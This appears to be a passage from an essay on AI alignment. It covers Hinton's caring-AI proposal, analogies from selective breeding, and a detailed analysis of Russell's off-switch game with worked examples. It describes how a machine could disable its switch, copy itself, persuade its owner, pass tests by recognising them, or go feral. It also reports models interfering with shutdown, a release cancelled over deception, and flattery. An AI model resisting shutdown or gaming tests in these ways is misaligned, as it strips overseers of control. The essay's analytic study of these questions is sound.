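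Suppose another month of nursing raises a baby's chance of survival by 10 percentage points and lowers the next baby's by 15. For the mother, the balance is 10 − 15 = −5, so selection favours weaning. For the baby, it is 10 − 15/2 = 2.5, so selection favours more milk. This conflict is visible when a young monkey screams as its mother pushes it off the nipple. The mother is stronger and usually gets her way.

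Natural selection therefore made care strong but conditional. A giant panda that bears twins in the wild usually raises one and lets the other die. This conditionality seems more important than whether a maternal instinct exists at all, which Futurism's *Mommy Issues* questions. "Instinct" may well be the wrong word, since human mothering owes a great deal to learning and to other people's help, but Hinton needs only a reliable disposition to care, whatever its origin.

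A female rat that has never given birth tends to avoid newborn pups. In 1972 Joseph Terkel and Jay Rosenblatt connected the bloodstreams of such females to those of rats that had just given birth, and the females began looking after pups within about a day. Without new mothers' blood, this takes roughly a week in the company of pups. Hormones bring on the care by acting on existing brain circuits, without making the rat more intelligent. This fits the orthogonality thesis, and it means that a machine's intelligence alone is no reason to expect maternal care from it.

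People are not the biological offspring of machines, so a machine would have to care about creatures unlike itself. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, LeCun said that humans and many other species protect helpless or cute animals, including some they might otherwise eat, as a side effect of parental instincts. But care that depends on cues can go to the wrong recipient. A cuckoo chick pushes a reed warbler's eggs out of the nest, and the warbler keeps feeding the chick because it begs as loudly as a whole brood. A machine that had learned to respond to signs of human happiness might similarly end up producing those signs without making people happy.

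### Whether anyone could build it

Hinton said in 2025 that he did not know how to do this technically. LeCun replied that the idea was a simplified version of what he had advocated for years: building AI systems that can only pursue the objectives people give them, within fixed guardrails. The main guardrails would be subservience to humans and empathy. There would also be many simple rules, such as not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife.

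Subservience and empathy can conflict. If a drunk man tells his car to let him drive, a subservient car would obey, but an empathetic one would refuse. Hinton would presumably prefer the empathetic car, since a mother does not obey her baby. LeCun wants both guardrails, so he would need to decide which takes priority when they conflict.

Designers would also have to specify the empathy. LeCun's design includes hardwired drives, one of which rewards the system for perceiving joy in nearby humans. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that such a design leaves the hard part of alignment unsolved. A machine rewarded for seeing joyful faces could tell jokes or cure diseases, but it could also drug the water supply, so Russell's Midas problem remains even with a kinder objective.

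When an interviewer asked Hinton in November 2025 whether work on his proposal had begun, he answered "Not really". Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, quotes this answer and begins that work in a very small simulated world. A few people in it become thirsty and ask a program for water. The program can bring the water or continue its own task, which earns it a reward. At first, a second network, the "mother", blocks the program's harmful choices and trains it to reproduce the mother's judgements. Balogh then removes the mother and keeps raising the reward for the program's own task.

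His results depend on how the care affects each decision. To simplify his numbers, suppose that bringing water is worth 3 and that the program multiplies the value of its own task by 0.2 if doing it would leave somebody thirsty. The program then leaves the person thirsty once its task is worth more than 15, because 0.2 × 15 = 3. Balogh instead uses a veto, which removes the harmful action from the options if an acceptable one exists. No reward can override the veto, and the protected networks caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes.

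Balogh acknowledges the limits of his approach. He fixed the list of harms in advance, described situations to the program using 27 roles, and put the veto where the program's learning could not alter it. His system therefore resembles LeCun's guardrails at least as much as a mother's love. He also has no general result on whether such a program would choose to keep its care if it could remove it, a question that matters a great deal to Hinton.

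Hinton predicts that most caring machines would keep their maternal instinct "because they don't want us to die". Similarly, a mother who loves her child would refuse a pill that made her stop, because she can foresee what would happen to the child. Hinton is in effect using instrumental goals to people's advantage, since a machine that protects its goals will also protect a good one. This reasoning is sound, but it also implies that a slightly wrong goal would be just as hard to correct.

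He has become more insistent but not more specific. In Toronto he called the idea "the best I can do here, so far", and said that only caring AIs would protect people from rogue ones. Egan's *Godfather of AI* (2026) quotes him in August as saying that people might be able to make machines care more about people than about themselves "because we're still in control". IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) reports that by October he was saying humanity would be "toast" unless they did, and adds that researchers have no established method for making machines care in this way.

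It helps that humans are still in control. Developers decide which systems to keep, copy and sell, and people have changed the temperament of other animals by making the same kinds of decisions.

### Foxes bred for tameness

In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes in Novosibirsk to find out how wolves might have become dogs. He and his colleague Lyudmila Trut, who later ran the experiment, started with about 30 males and 100 females, mostly from a fur farm in Estonia. An experimenter regularly offered each pup food while trying to stroke it. When the foxes were seven or eight months old, the team graded their tameness. Foxes in the lowest class fled or bit, those in the middle put up with handling, and those in the highest wagged their tails and whined. Only the tamest bred, about 5 per cent of males and 20 per cent of females. The team did not train the foxes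 and limited their contact with people, so that differences between generations would reflect inheritance.

By the sixth generation, some pups were so eager for human company that the team had to add a new top class, the "elite", for foxes that whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters as dogs do. Trut reported in 1999 that elite foxes made up 18 per cent of pups in the tenth generation, 35 per cent in the twentieth, and 70 to 80 per cent after more than thirty.

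The breeder's equation, a standard formula in genetics, explains the steady progress. The average improvement in the offspring is *R* = *h*² × *S*, where *S* is how far the chosen parents exceed the average and *h*² is the heritable share of the variation in the trait. In a made-up example, if the chosen parents score 3 points above average for tameness and *h*² is 0.3, their pups should average 0.9 points above the old mean. The breeder then repeats the process with the tamest of those pups. This works only if the score measures the trait she wants.

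Belyaev's team confirmed that breeding foxes for tameness changed their bodies as well as their behaviour. After twelve generations, the tame foxes had little more than half as much stress hormone in their blood as ordinary farm foxes.

But the foxes were not wild to begin with. In 2020 Kathryn Lord and colleagues traced their ancestry to fur farms in eastern Canada, where people had been breeding foxes since the late nineteenth century and had favoured calm ones. Old photographs show farmers there with tame foxes, some with the white patches that Belyaev's team later presented as a by-product of selection for tameness. Belyaev had noticed that about one farm fox in ten showed little fear or aggression. Trut and two colleagues replied that the Canadian foxes were very different from hers, and nobody disputes that tameness increased greatly in Novosibirsk. Still, the experiment is better evidence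 that breeders can strengthen an existing disposition than that they can create one. Language models may likewise start with some disposition to kindness that can be strengthened, since the human writing they learn from contains plenty of kindness, though it also contains cruelty.

### Breeding or natural selection

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, expects selection to work in the opposite direction. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour and may become a dominant force in AI development. The biologist Richard Lewontin set out the three conditions selection needs in 1970. Individuals must differ, some kinds must survive and reproduce more than others, and offspring must resemble their parents. AI systems meet all three, because developers make many versions, drop the unsuccessful ones and base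 new systems on old ones.

Hendrycks thinks companies and governments will adopt whichever AI agents help them beat their rivals, and that these agents will tend to be deceptive, power-seeking and weakly bound by morals. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which he wrote with two colleagues, imagines an AI manager that lays off thousands of people and treats this as efficiency, although nobody in the story set out to build a ruthless machine.

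Even a small advantage, if it lasts, can make ruthless agents the majority. Suppose that 1 per cent of the agents in use are ruthless and that their numbers grow 5 per cent faster than the others' in each round of replacement. The ratio of ruthless to scrupulous agents starts at 1 to 99 and rises by a factor of 1.05 each round, so ruthless agents become the majority after about 95 rounds. With a 20 per cent advantage, it takes about 26. But if customers, courts and engineers punish ruthlessness enough to turn the advantage into a disadvantage, the ratio falls each round and ruthless agents disappear.

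Boudry and Friederich dispute which of these cases applies. Lewontin's conditions also describe the breeding of dogs, they point out, and many breeds are meek and obedient because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from reproducing. Biologists can treat breeding as a kind of natural selection for most purposes, as Hendrycks does, but whether to expect selfishness depends on who controls reproduction. AI models do not produce their own successors by fighting other models in the wild; people decide which systems to release, and they generally want helpful ones.

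They add that domestication does not guarantee safety, because breeders may want dangerous traits. Some people breed dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for lethality. The Novosibirsk team also bred a second line of foxes for aggression, as successfully as the tame one.

It could also come from competition among breeders, so Boudry and Friederich look at other risky industries. Commercial flying became much safer while airlines competed hard, since passengers avoid airlines that crash. Pan Am went bankrupt partly because the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed its security failures. Pinker argues more broadly that the "culture of safety in advanced societies" will deal with the risks of AI. Russell replies that a safety culture consists of people who point out what might go wrong, so it is no reason for them to be quiet.

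The comparison with airlines is encouraging only where the customer bears the harm, as passengers do in a plane crash. Someone who buys an AI manager is usually not among the people it lays off, and may prefer a ruthless one. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge two further differences, that AI has a far wider range of uses than aircraft and that engineers understand much less of how it works. They answer that breeders have always worked with animals they didn't understand, and that this did not make their selection blind. But breeders' lack of understanding did sometimes lead to unpleasant results. American breeders released the Lenape potato in the 1960s because it made excellent crisps, and had to withdraw it a few years later because it contained too much of a natural poison.

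Hendrycks shows that selection for selfishness could happen, and Boudry and Friederich show that competition alone does not guarantee it. Their position seems to describe most AI development so far better than his. But it depends on people continuing to control selection, and the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels doubt that they will. In a paper of April 2026, whose abstract appears in The Living Library, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without that control. In Tierra, a simulated ecosystem from the 1990s, small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time, and parasitic programs soon appeared.

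The three think some current methods are moving in that direction. One of their examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that repeatedly rewrites its own code and tests the new versions. Boudry answers that this is still breeding, because people chose the coding tests that decide which versions survive. The three also point to models that anyone can download, copy and modify, so nobody controls the whole population. Boudry compares this with the thousands of farmers who produced medieval crops and dog breeds without any central plan. He is right that breeding doesn't require a central plan, but one careless person might release a program that copies itself, which could do far more widespread damage than a farmer's mistake with his own wheat.

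### Where breeding stops being a good model

Belyaev's team was far cleverer than its foxes, and a fox did not know that wagging its tail would decide whether it had pups. AI may be as clever as its developers, or cleverer, and may know which behaviour they are selecting for. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also object that breeders usually select for things like milk, fur or sugar content, which do not affect who is in charge, whereas developers select AI for cognitive ability, "closing the very gap that enables human control". The foxes are an exception to the claim about breeders, since they were bred for tameness. But they were not also bred to outwit their keepers, and AI developers are attempting something close to selecting for both.

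Boudry replies that greater ability does not bring a wish to escape. This follows from the orthogonality thesis if he means a wish to escape as an end in itself, but it does not answer Russell's point that a machine could seek escape as a means to another goal. It also does not address the separate worry that a more able system could make it harder for people to see what they are selecting.

Suppose a developer tests 100 candidate systems, of which 90 are harmless, 5 are openly hostile, and 5 are hostile but clever enough to behave well whenever they recognise a test. She discards the 5 that misbehave. The hostile share falls from 10 per cent to about 5, but the hostile systems that remain can all pass the test, so running it again would remove none of them. The breeder's equation still holds, but the trait she is selecting for is good conduct in tests. She would need something like Belyaev's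 blood samples to find out whether anything else had changed.

Boudry and Friederich consider this objection nearly circular, because a system would hide its selfishness only if it was already selfish. That is a fair answer to Hendrycks, who needs selection to explain where the selfishness comes from, but not to Ngo, who thinks training can produce unwanted goals by accident, without any natural selection. Boudry and Friederich accept that deception could still lead to catastrophe and claim only that natural selection would not be the cause.

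They also agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems "went feral", escaping human control and reproducing by themselves, attempts to destroy them could make matters worse, as antibiotics can breed resistant bacteria. Suppose 100 out of a million stray copies can evade a clean-up that removes 99 per cent of the rest. The evaders make up 0.01 per cent of the population at first, about 1 per cent after one clean-up, half after two and 99 per cent after three.

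Boudry thinks some AI systems will probably go feral one day, but that this would not be disastrous. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has lasted for decades without a catastrophe, and notes that parasites rarely exterminate their hosts. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) say the danger is too grave to judge by intuition, and invoke the principle that scientific uncertainty does not justify delaying precautions. In a release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they call for "absolute and complete" human control over AI reproduction.

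In a footnote, Boudry mentions an exception to his rule about parasites and predators. Humans drove many large animals to extinction because humans were uniquely intelligent, which is the gorilla problem. Boudry answers that feral AIs would have to compete with tame ones, which people would send to hunt them down. Hinton relies on caring machines to do the same job. In both plans, the protectors would have to be at least as capable as the systems they were fighting, and people would have to be sure of the protectors' loyalty before the fight began.

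## Machines designed to defer in Russell's off-switch game

Hinton wants to build machines that care about people, while Russell wants to build machines that try to give people what they want but are never sure what that is. He thinks such a machine would have a reason to accept correction, because it would learn more about what people want. Unlike the ancestors of gorillas, who had no chance to shape humans in this way, people can choose what they build.

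### Why people might not be able to switch a machine off

Many people's first response to the gorilla problem is that we could just switch a dangerous machine off, which works only if the machine leaves the switch alone. Russell examined this response with Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). A machine with a fixed objective, like the one that fetches coffee, scores higher if it disables the switch. A clever machine could do this by cutting a wire, copying itself to another computer, or talking its owner out of pressing the button. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that switching off an advanced system may be no easier than winning at Go against AlphaGo, a program that defeated the world's best players.

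Russell says much the same in an interview in Estonian, ERR's *TI pioneer*. Nobody can unplug a clever AI system, so he thinks AI agents need a cryptographic shutdown code that a dangerous system could not crack, disable or escape by copying itself. The code would restrain a machine that had a reason to resist shutdown, but his main proposal is to remove that reason.

Nate Soares and colleagues tried something similar in 2015, adjusting a machine's objective so that it would let people switch it off. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this can at best make the machine indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. Such a machine has no reason either to resist being switched off or to keep the switch working.

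### Three principles and a game about paperclips

In *Human Compatible*, Russell gives developers three principles to follow:

1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible.
2. The machine starts out uncertain about what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

"Preferences" here cover everything a person might care about, however far in the future. Russell also uses "behaviour" broadly, to include commands, requests, things people have made and their failure to act.

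An assistance game is a mathematical version of these principles. The simplest kind has one person and one machine. Both get the same reward, which depends on the person's preferences. The person knows her preferences, while the machine starts with probabilities for what they might be and revises those probabilities as it watches her.

Russell presented a small example in slides that the Future of Life Institute (2019) published. A woman values a paperclip at 49 cents and a staple at 51 cents, but the machine has no information about how she divides a dollar between the two. First she makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. Then the machine makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

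If she ignored the machine, she would make two staples, worth $1.02. The machine would conclude that she prefers staples and make 90 of them, bringing the total to $46.92. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up two cents but teaches the machine that she values the two about equally. It then makes 50 of each, and the total is $51.00.

### How the off-switch game works

The off-switch game is an assistance game with a single decision. The machine is considering an action whose value to a person, *U*, may be positive or negative. She knows *U*, but the machine has only probabilities for its possible values. The machine can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let her decide whether to allow it or switch the machine off.

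If the machine acts at once, the expected value is E[*U*], the average of *U* over everything the machine thinks possible. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it lets the human decide, she allows the action when *U* is positive and stops it when *U* is negative, so the expected value is E[max(*U*, 0)]. Since max(*U*, 0) is never lower than *U* or 0, deferring has at least as high an expected value as either alternative. It is strictly better whenever the machine thinks *U* could be either positive or negative.

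Russell's example is a machine deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for a busy woman called Harriet. By its estimate, the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is therefore worth 10 on average. If the machine asks first, there is a 60 per cent chance she says yes to a booking worth 30 on average, and a 40 per cent chance she says no, which is worth 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 on average. The extra 8 comes from the bad bookings she prevents, which would lose her 20 on average (0.4 × 20 = 8).

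This works only if the machine treats her decision as evidence about *U*. Suppose it thought that she pressed the switch at random 40 per cent of the time. Waiting for her would then be worth only 0.6 × 10 = 6, less than the 10 it expects from booking at once. A machine with a fixed objective also does better not to wait, even when she has excellent reasons to switch it off, because her reasons do not affect its score.

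Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that, under certain assumptions, free information never lowers a decision-maker's expected utility. Harriet's answer is free information about whether *U* is positive.

The result holds even when the machine is only slightly uncertain. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) considers a machine that is 90 per cent sure Harriet will like the hotel, where its possible value to her ranges from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so the machine should still ask, but it now gains only 0.5 by doing so.

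### When the person makes mistakes

So far Harriet has always known what is good for her and pressed the right button. Suppose instead she chooses wrongly with a fixed probability *e*, whatever is at stake. When the machine is uncertain, deferring to her is worth 18 × (1 − *e*) − 8*e*, or 18 − 26*e*. When it is nearly certain, deferring is worth 40.5 − 41*e*.

| How often Harriet chooses wrongly | Deferring when the machine is uncertain (booking at once is worth 10) | Deferring when the machine is nearly certain (booking at once is worth 40) |
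|---|---|---|
| Never | 18 | 40.5 |
| 1% | 17.7 | 40.1 |
| 5% | 16.7 | 38.5 |
| 10% | 15.4 | 36.4 |
| 30% | 10.2 | 28.2 |
| 40% | 7.6 | 24.1 |

The uncertain machine should defer as long as the human chooses wrongly less than about 31 per cent of the time, but the nearly certain machine should defer only while her error rate is below about 1.2 per cent, and few people are that reliable about anything complicated.

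People make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, so instead of a fixed error rate, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that Harriet allows the action with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−*U*/β)), where *U* is the action's value to her and a larger β means a less reliable person. If β is 5, she allows an action worth −5 to her about 27 per cent of the time, but one worth −40 only about once in 3,000 times. Deferring to her is then worth about 40.2 to the nearly certain machine, so it should still ask. If β is 10, deferring is worth about 39.5 and the machine should book without her.

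Sometimes a machine ought to ignore the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler alone to preschool, which should not give the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (2017) adds the case of stock trades that take milliseconds, too little time for a person to process the data. These exceptions are sensible, but in both, the machine's own estimate of the person's reliability determines whether it defers. A machine far more intelligent than any adult might estimate that adults are about as reliable as toddlers, and for some decisions it would be right.

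Asking also takes up the person's time. The nearly certain machine gains only 0.5 by asking, so it should book the room without asking if the interruption to Harriet outweighs that gain. That would be harmless if she could still cancel. The game does not distinguish between a machine that acts without asking and one that disables its switch, although people would mind the second far more.

A designer could make the machine defer more by making it less certain than the evidence warrants, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this also makes it less useful. An assistant that cannot tell which hotels Harriet might like cannot make sensible suggestions. They also find that this loss grows with the number of actions the machine can choose from, so they expect oversight to be harder to secure for complex decisions.

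### When the machine has learned a lot, or learned the wrong thing

A machine that learns from people will become more certain over time. Suppose that after years of booking hotels for Harriet, it estimates that a particular hotel is worth between 45 and 55 to her. Booking at once is worth 50. Asking her first is also worth 50 if she never errs, and 49.5 if she errs 1 per cent of the time, so the machine gains nothing by deferring. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about AI, calls this the problem of fully updated deference.

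Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept a version of this criticism. In their game, Harriet's decision is the machine's only source of information about what she wants. If it had another source, such as ten years of her messages and receipts, the machine might disable its off switch, learn what it needed from that source, and then decide for itself whether to act.

Russell replies that the machine should never become completely certain about what people want. In *Human Compatible*, he requires it to assign some probability, however small, to every preference a person could logically have. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that a machine which knew Harriet's preferences exactly could still lack some fact that she knows. For example, she might have heard that the hotel flooded last night. This possibility is a good reason to keep the switch, but it becomes a weaker reason as machines come to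 know more than people do.

A machine that has learned Harriet's preferences correctly arguably doesn't need to defer, because it will do what she wants anyway. The danger comes from a machine that is confident but wrong about her preferences. Ryan Carey examined this possibility in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018); CIRL is an older name for assistance games. In his scenarios, a programmer's mistake in describing the possible rewards removes the machine's incentive to obey a shutdown command.

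Suppose a programmer accidentally leaves out the possibility that Harriet dislikes hotels. The machine believes a booking is worth between 10 and 60 to her, when it is actually worth −30. If she tries to stop the machine, it can only interpret this as a mistake. She can't correct the machine by objecting, because it has no way to represent her dislike of hotels.

Russell's rule about giving every preference some probability would prevent this particular error, but a very small probability may not help in time. Suppose the machine puts the chance that she hates the hotel at 1 in 10,000 and thinks she presses the wrong button 1 per cent of the time. After she presses the switch once, it should raise that chance to only about 1 per cent, so it would still regard the press as a slip. If the switch still worked and she pressed it twice more, the machine would be about 99 per cent sure that she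 hated the hotel, assuming her mistakes were independent.

Carey argues that safety should not depend on programmers getting a machine's whole set of beliefs right. He would prefer a shutdown system that relies on only one small component, which people could check thoroughly. Russell's cryptographic shutdown code would be a safeguard of this kind. Russell's call for such a code suggests that he does not expect deference that comes from uncertainty to be enough on its own.

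### When the machine knows something the person does not

In the original game, Harriet knows everything relevant that the machine knows. Russell and several colleagues later dropped this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani et al., 2024). They found that a machine can then have a reason to bypass its switch even if the person never makes a mistake and both want exactly the same thing.

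In the main example, a person wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The machine has code to delete them, written for one of the two versions, and only the machine knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| Her computer | Value of running code written for 1.0 | Value of running code written for 2.0 |
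|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | 5 |

If the machine always asks, she should refuse on version 1.0, where the average is −1, and agree on version 2.0, where it is 2. This plan is worth (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. The old code can at worst fail harmlessly, so they do better if the machine runs it without asking and asks only about the new code. She then knows that any question is about the new code, and refuses if she has version 1.0. This is worth (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75.

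The machine could solve this by telling her which code it has. She could then allow only the two good combinations, which would be worth (3 + 5) / 4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove that if the machine can pass on everything it has observed, it can always defer without any loss. But in some of their examples, a partial remedy, such as telling the person more about her own computer or letting the machine send a slightly longer message, makes it optimal for the machine to defer less often.

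In practice, a very capable machine may know more than it could explain to anyone, just as a surgeon knows more than she could explain to her patient. Garber and colleagues also prove that a machine that observes everything the person observes never needs to defer. Human preferences are the main thing that people know and machines don't, so the case for deference depends on machines not learning them too well from other sources.

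### Whether a machine would want to learn

One of Neth's two further objections is that a machine might not always value information. Good's theorem applies to an agent that maximises expected value and is certain to revise its probabilities exactly as the rules of probability require. People may prefer machines that, like many people, give extra weight to the worst outcome, and such a machine will sometimes refuse free information because it might be misleading. Exact revision is also too hard to compute in general, so real machines would only approximate it. A sophisticated machine would take this into account, and Neth argues that any doubt about its future reasoning can make it rational to avoid learning in some situations.

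This shows that the result is not a guarantee, but "some situations" could be rare. A designer could also choose decision rules that don't make machines avoid information. Neth answers that this would be a real drawback, because people who care about risk may want machines that care about it too.

His other objection seems more serious in practice. Even a machine that values information may misunderstand Harriet and hear "no" when she said "yes". In the hotel example, mishearing her has the same effect as her making a mistake, so the nearly certain machine should stop asking if it expects to mishear more than about 1.2 per cent of her answers. Spoken instructions are often less clear than that threshold requires, and inferring what a person wants from years of behaviour is much harder than hearing a yes or no. Russell himself points out that a machine that assumed people were perfectly rational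 might see someone lose at chess and conclude that she wanted to lose.

An off switch also doesn't stop a machine from changing people's preferences. If the machine can persuade Harriet to like expensive hotels, she will approve the booking and see no reason to use the switch. Russell recognises this danger and compares it to the way propaganda makes people easier to rule. He lists it among the open problems, along with whether the machine should serve Harriet as she is today or as she will be in ten years.

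Another open problem is what to do when people disagree. In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell replies that conflicting values are "far from impossible to handle", giving the example of a machine that maximises the sum of everyone's utility. Suppose an action is worth 5 to each of two people and −8 to a third. The sum is 2, so the machine would go ahead. If the third person reached for the switch, that would give the machine no new information, and it would have no reason to let her press it.

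### How far present systems follow the design

Assistance games exist mostly in theory and small experiments. In 2025 Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues, including Russell, trained an assistant this way for the video game Minecraft, where it had to work out what a player was trying to build. The large language models that most people use are trained differently.

Developers usually train such a model first on an enormous amount of text, then on human judgements of its answers. In the second step, they commonly fit a scoring program to people's ratings and adjust the model until its answers score highly. This follows Russell's principle about learning from human behaviour but mostly ignores his principle about uncertainty, because the model learns to maximise a fixed estimate of what people like. Garber and colleagues cite an argument that assistance games are better, partly because a machine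 that keeps learning while it acts can ask questions and wait for answers. Current chatbots sometimes ask what a user means, but nobody has shown that they do so because of a calculation like the one in the hotel example. In some tests, models have also interfered with attempts to shut them down.

Russell told ERR that today's chatbots tend to flatter because their training rewards answers people want to hear, even when those answers are false. At a summit in New Delhi, he called training language models on vast amounts of text "intrinsically unsafe" and said that companies cannot fix this by adding safety measures afterwards (Mint, *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit*, 2026).

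Other researchers have reached almost the opposite conclusion about the same technology. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he thinks current methods will be enough. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes him as saying that models trained on human writing understand human values "fairly innately now". David Dalrymple of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at the AI company Anthropic, argues that developers can improve their safeguards a little with each new model.

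If they are right, machines can learn what people value much more easily than Russell expected in 2019, which would help with one half of his proposal. The other half concerns what a machine does with this knowledge, and the orthogonality thesis still applies, since a machine can understand what people value without pursuing it. A machine that learned human values quickly and became very sure of them would also have less reason to defer.

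In early October 2026, after OpenAI scrapped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because tests had shown it to be deceptive, Russell said it was "about time", according to The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. A Ukrainian report of the same interview, InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), gives more of his reasoning. He regrets the term "value alignment", which he recalled first using in 2014, because people have come to think that the only solution is a perfectly aligned machine, one that knows exactly what humans want and helps them get it. He considers that goal unattainable, and he also rejects the idea that developers could align a system once and then leave it to run by itself.

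These remarks are consistent with Russell's earlier work, even if they sound like a retreat from it. His second principle has machines start out uncertain about what people want, and he worries that the word "alignment" encourages developers to build machines that are certain about it. But the remarks make the criticisms about errors more pressing. If perfect alignment is impossible, every machine will be somewhat wrong about what people want, and its safety will depend on how accurately it estimates how wrong it may be.

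### Would Harriet be in charge?

Harriet's decision settles what happens in the off-switch game only because the machine calculates that letting her decide will be better for her. If the calculation came out the other way, the machine would stop deferring. A king whose ministers obeyed only the orders they thought he would not regret would have very little power, however well they advised him. Russell's standard for supremacy is keeping power "forever", but Harriet keeps it only while her judgement adds something to the machine's.

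She is in a stronger position on autonomy, because her preferences can include wanting to run her own life. Suppose that being asked is worth 3 to her, whatever the answer. Deferring is then worth 43.5 − 41*e* to the nearly certain machine, so it should tolerate an error rate of up to about 8.5 per cent instead of 1.2. A machine that served her well would let her make some decisions that it could make better. Russell cites research suggesting that machines in assistance games will avoid changing things whose value they don't know, and that even a machine that knows nothing about a person's preferences will try to give her more options.

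This protection is only as strong as the preference behind it. Russell worries that people will hand the running of their civilisation to machines. Well-designed machines might then stand back so that people had to exert themselves, but exertion is tiring, and he fears that people would respond by building slightly more helpful machines. In Hindustan Times' *AGI will improve life, but it still several major breakthroughs away*, he asks what purpose human life would have even if people had solved the problem of keeping power. A machine that serves human preferences can't supply that purpose for people who no longer want to do anything for themselves.

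Russell's design weakens the claim that machines would gain control over humans as humans did over gorillas. Humans had aims of their own and gave gorillas little weight, whereas this machine's only aim would be to satisfy human preferences. The design leaves mostly intact the other claim, that the weaker party keeps only what the stronger allows. Harriet would keep what the machine allowed, but her own preferences would largely determine what that was, giving her far more influence over the machine than gorillas have over humans.

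A machine that defers to its user does not protect her from machines that somebody else has built differently. Russell is less hopeful about enforcement than about design. A would-be conqueror could "remove the safety catch" and run a machine with a fixed objective. Russell notes that people have done badly at stopping malicious software, which is a much smaller version of the same problem.

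## AI agents that exceeded their instructions in 2025 and 2026

An AI agent plans and acts over many steps through tools such as a web browser or an email account, with little supervision. Companies train agents largely by rewarding them for finishing tasks, which is close to what Russell calls the standard model. None of today's leading agents was built to Russell's own design. Their abilities are evidence about his claim that machines will become substantially more intelligent than humans. Their unauthorised actions are a first, small test of whether such ability would give machines control.

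### How much machines can do

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks models can finish. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put this length at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025. By May 2026 the tasks were too short to measure the best model, and METR could say only that its figure was at least 16 hours.

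*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added longer tasks and some that require judgement. Models kept improving exponentially at some kinds of work, but did worse where judgement mattered. METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. They are improving at work that requires judgement too, since METR rates the newest models "borderline above the bar" at designing tests and those of a year ago "clearly below the bar".

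The steady doubling in METR's chart partly depends on how hard tasks of different lengths are for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-examined results from 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty hardly rises as task length increases from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models crossed the easier range between 2023 and early 2025, so the chart probably exaggerates their progress in those years. There is less reason to think it exaggerates progress since then.

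Agents appear less capable in records of real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete tasks given to them by the company's researchers. Between March and October 2026, the agents' success rate without help rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. They succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

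Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that agents at OpenAI reach 80 per cent success only on tasks of about 16 minutes, and those at Google only on tasks of about nine. Estimates based on METR's chart are 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure. Part of this gap may arise because METR times generally skilled programmers, while an expert in the particular field can be up to ten times faster. Even after a tenfold correction, the chart would still overstate task length about threefold. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities, met the institute's standard for its employees.

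A success rate of 46 per cent can be high or low, depending on the job. A plan with five steps that each succeed 46 per cent of the time will work only about 2 times in 100. But if five agents attempt the same step independently, at least one will succeed about 95 per cent of the time, which is enough if somebody can identify the successful attempt. In mathematics and coding, a computer can often check the answer, and developers can use the same checks to train the models. Nobody can check as quickly whether a new direction for research was a good choice.

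### When machines might surpass people

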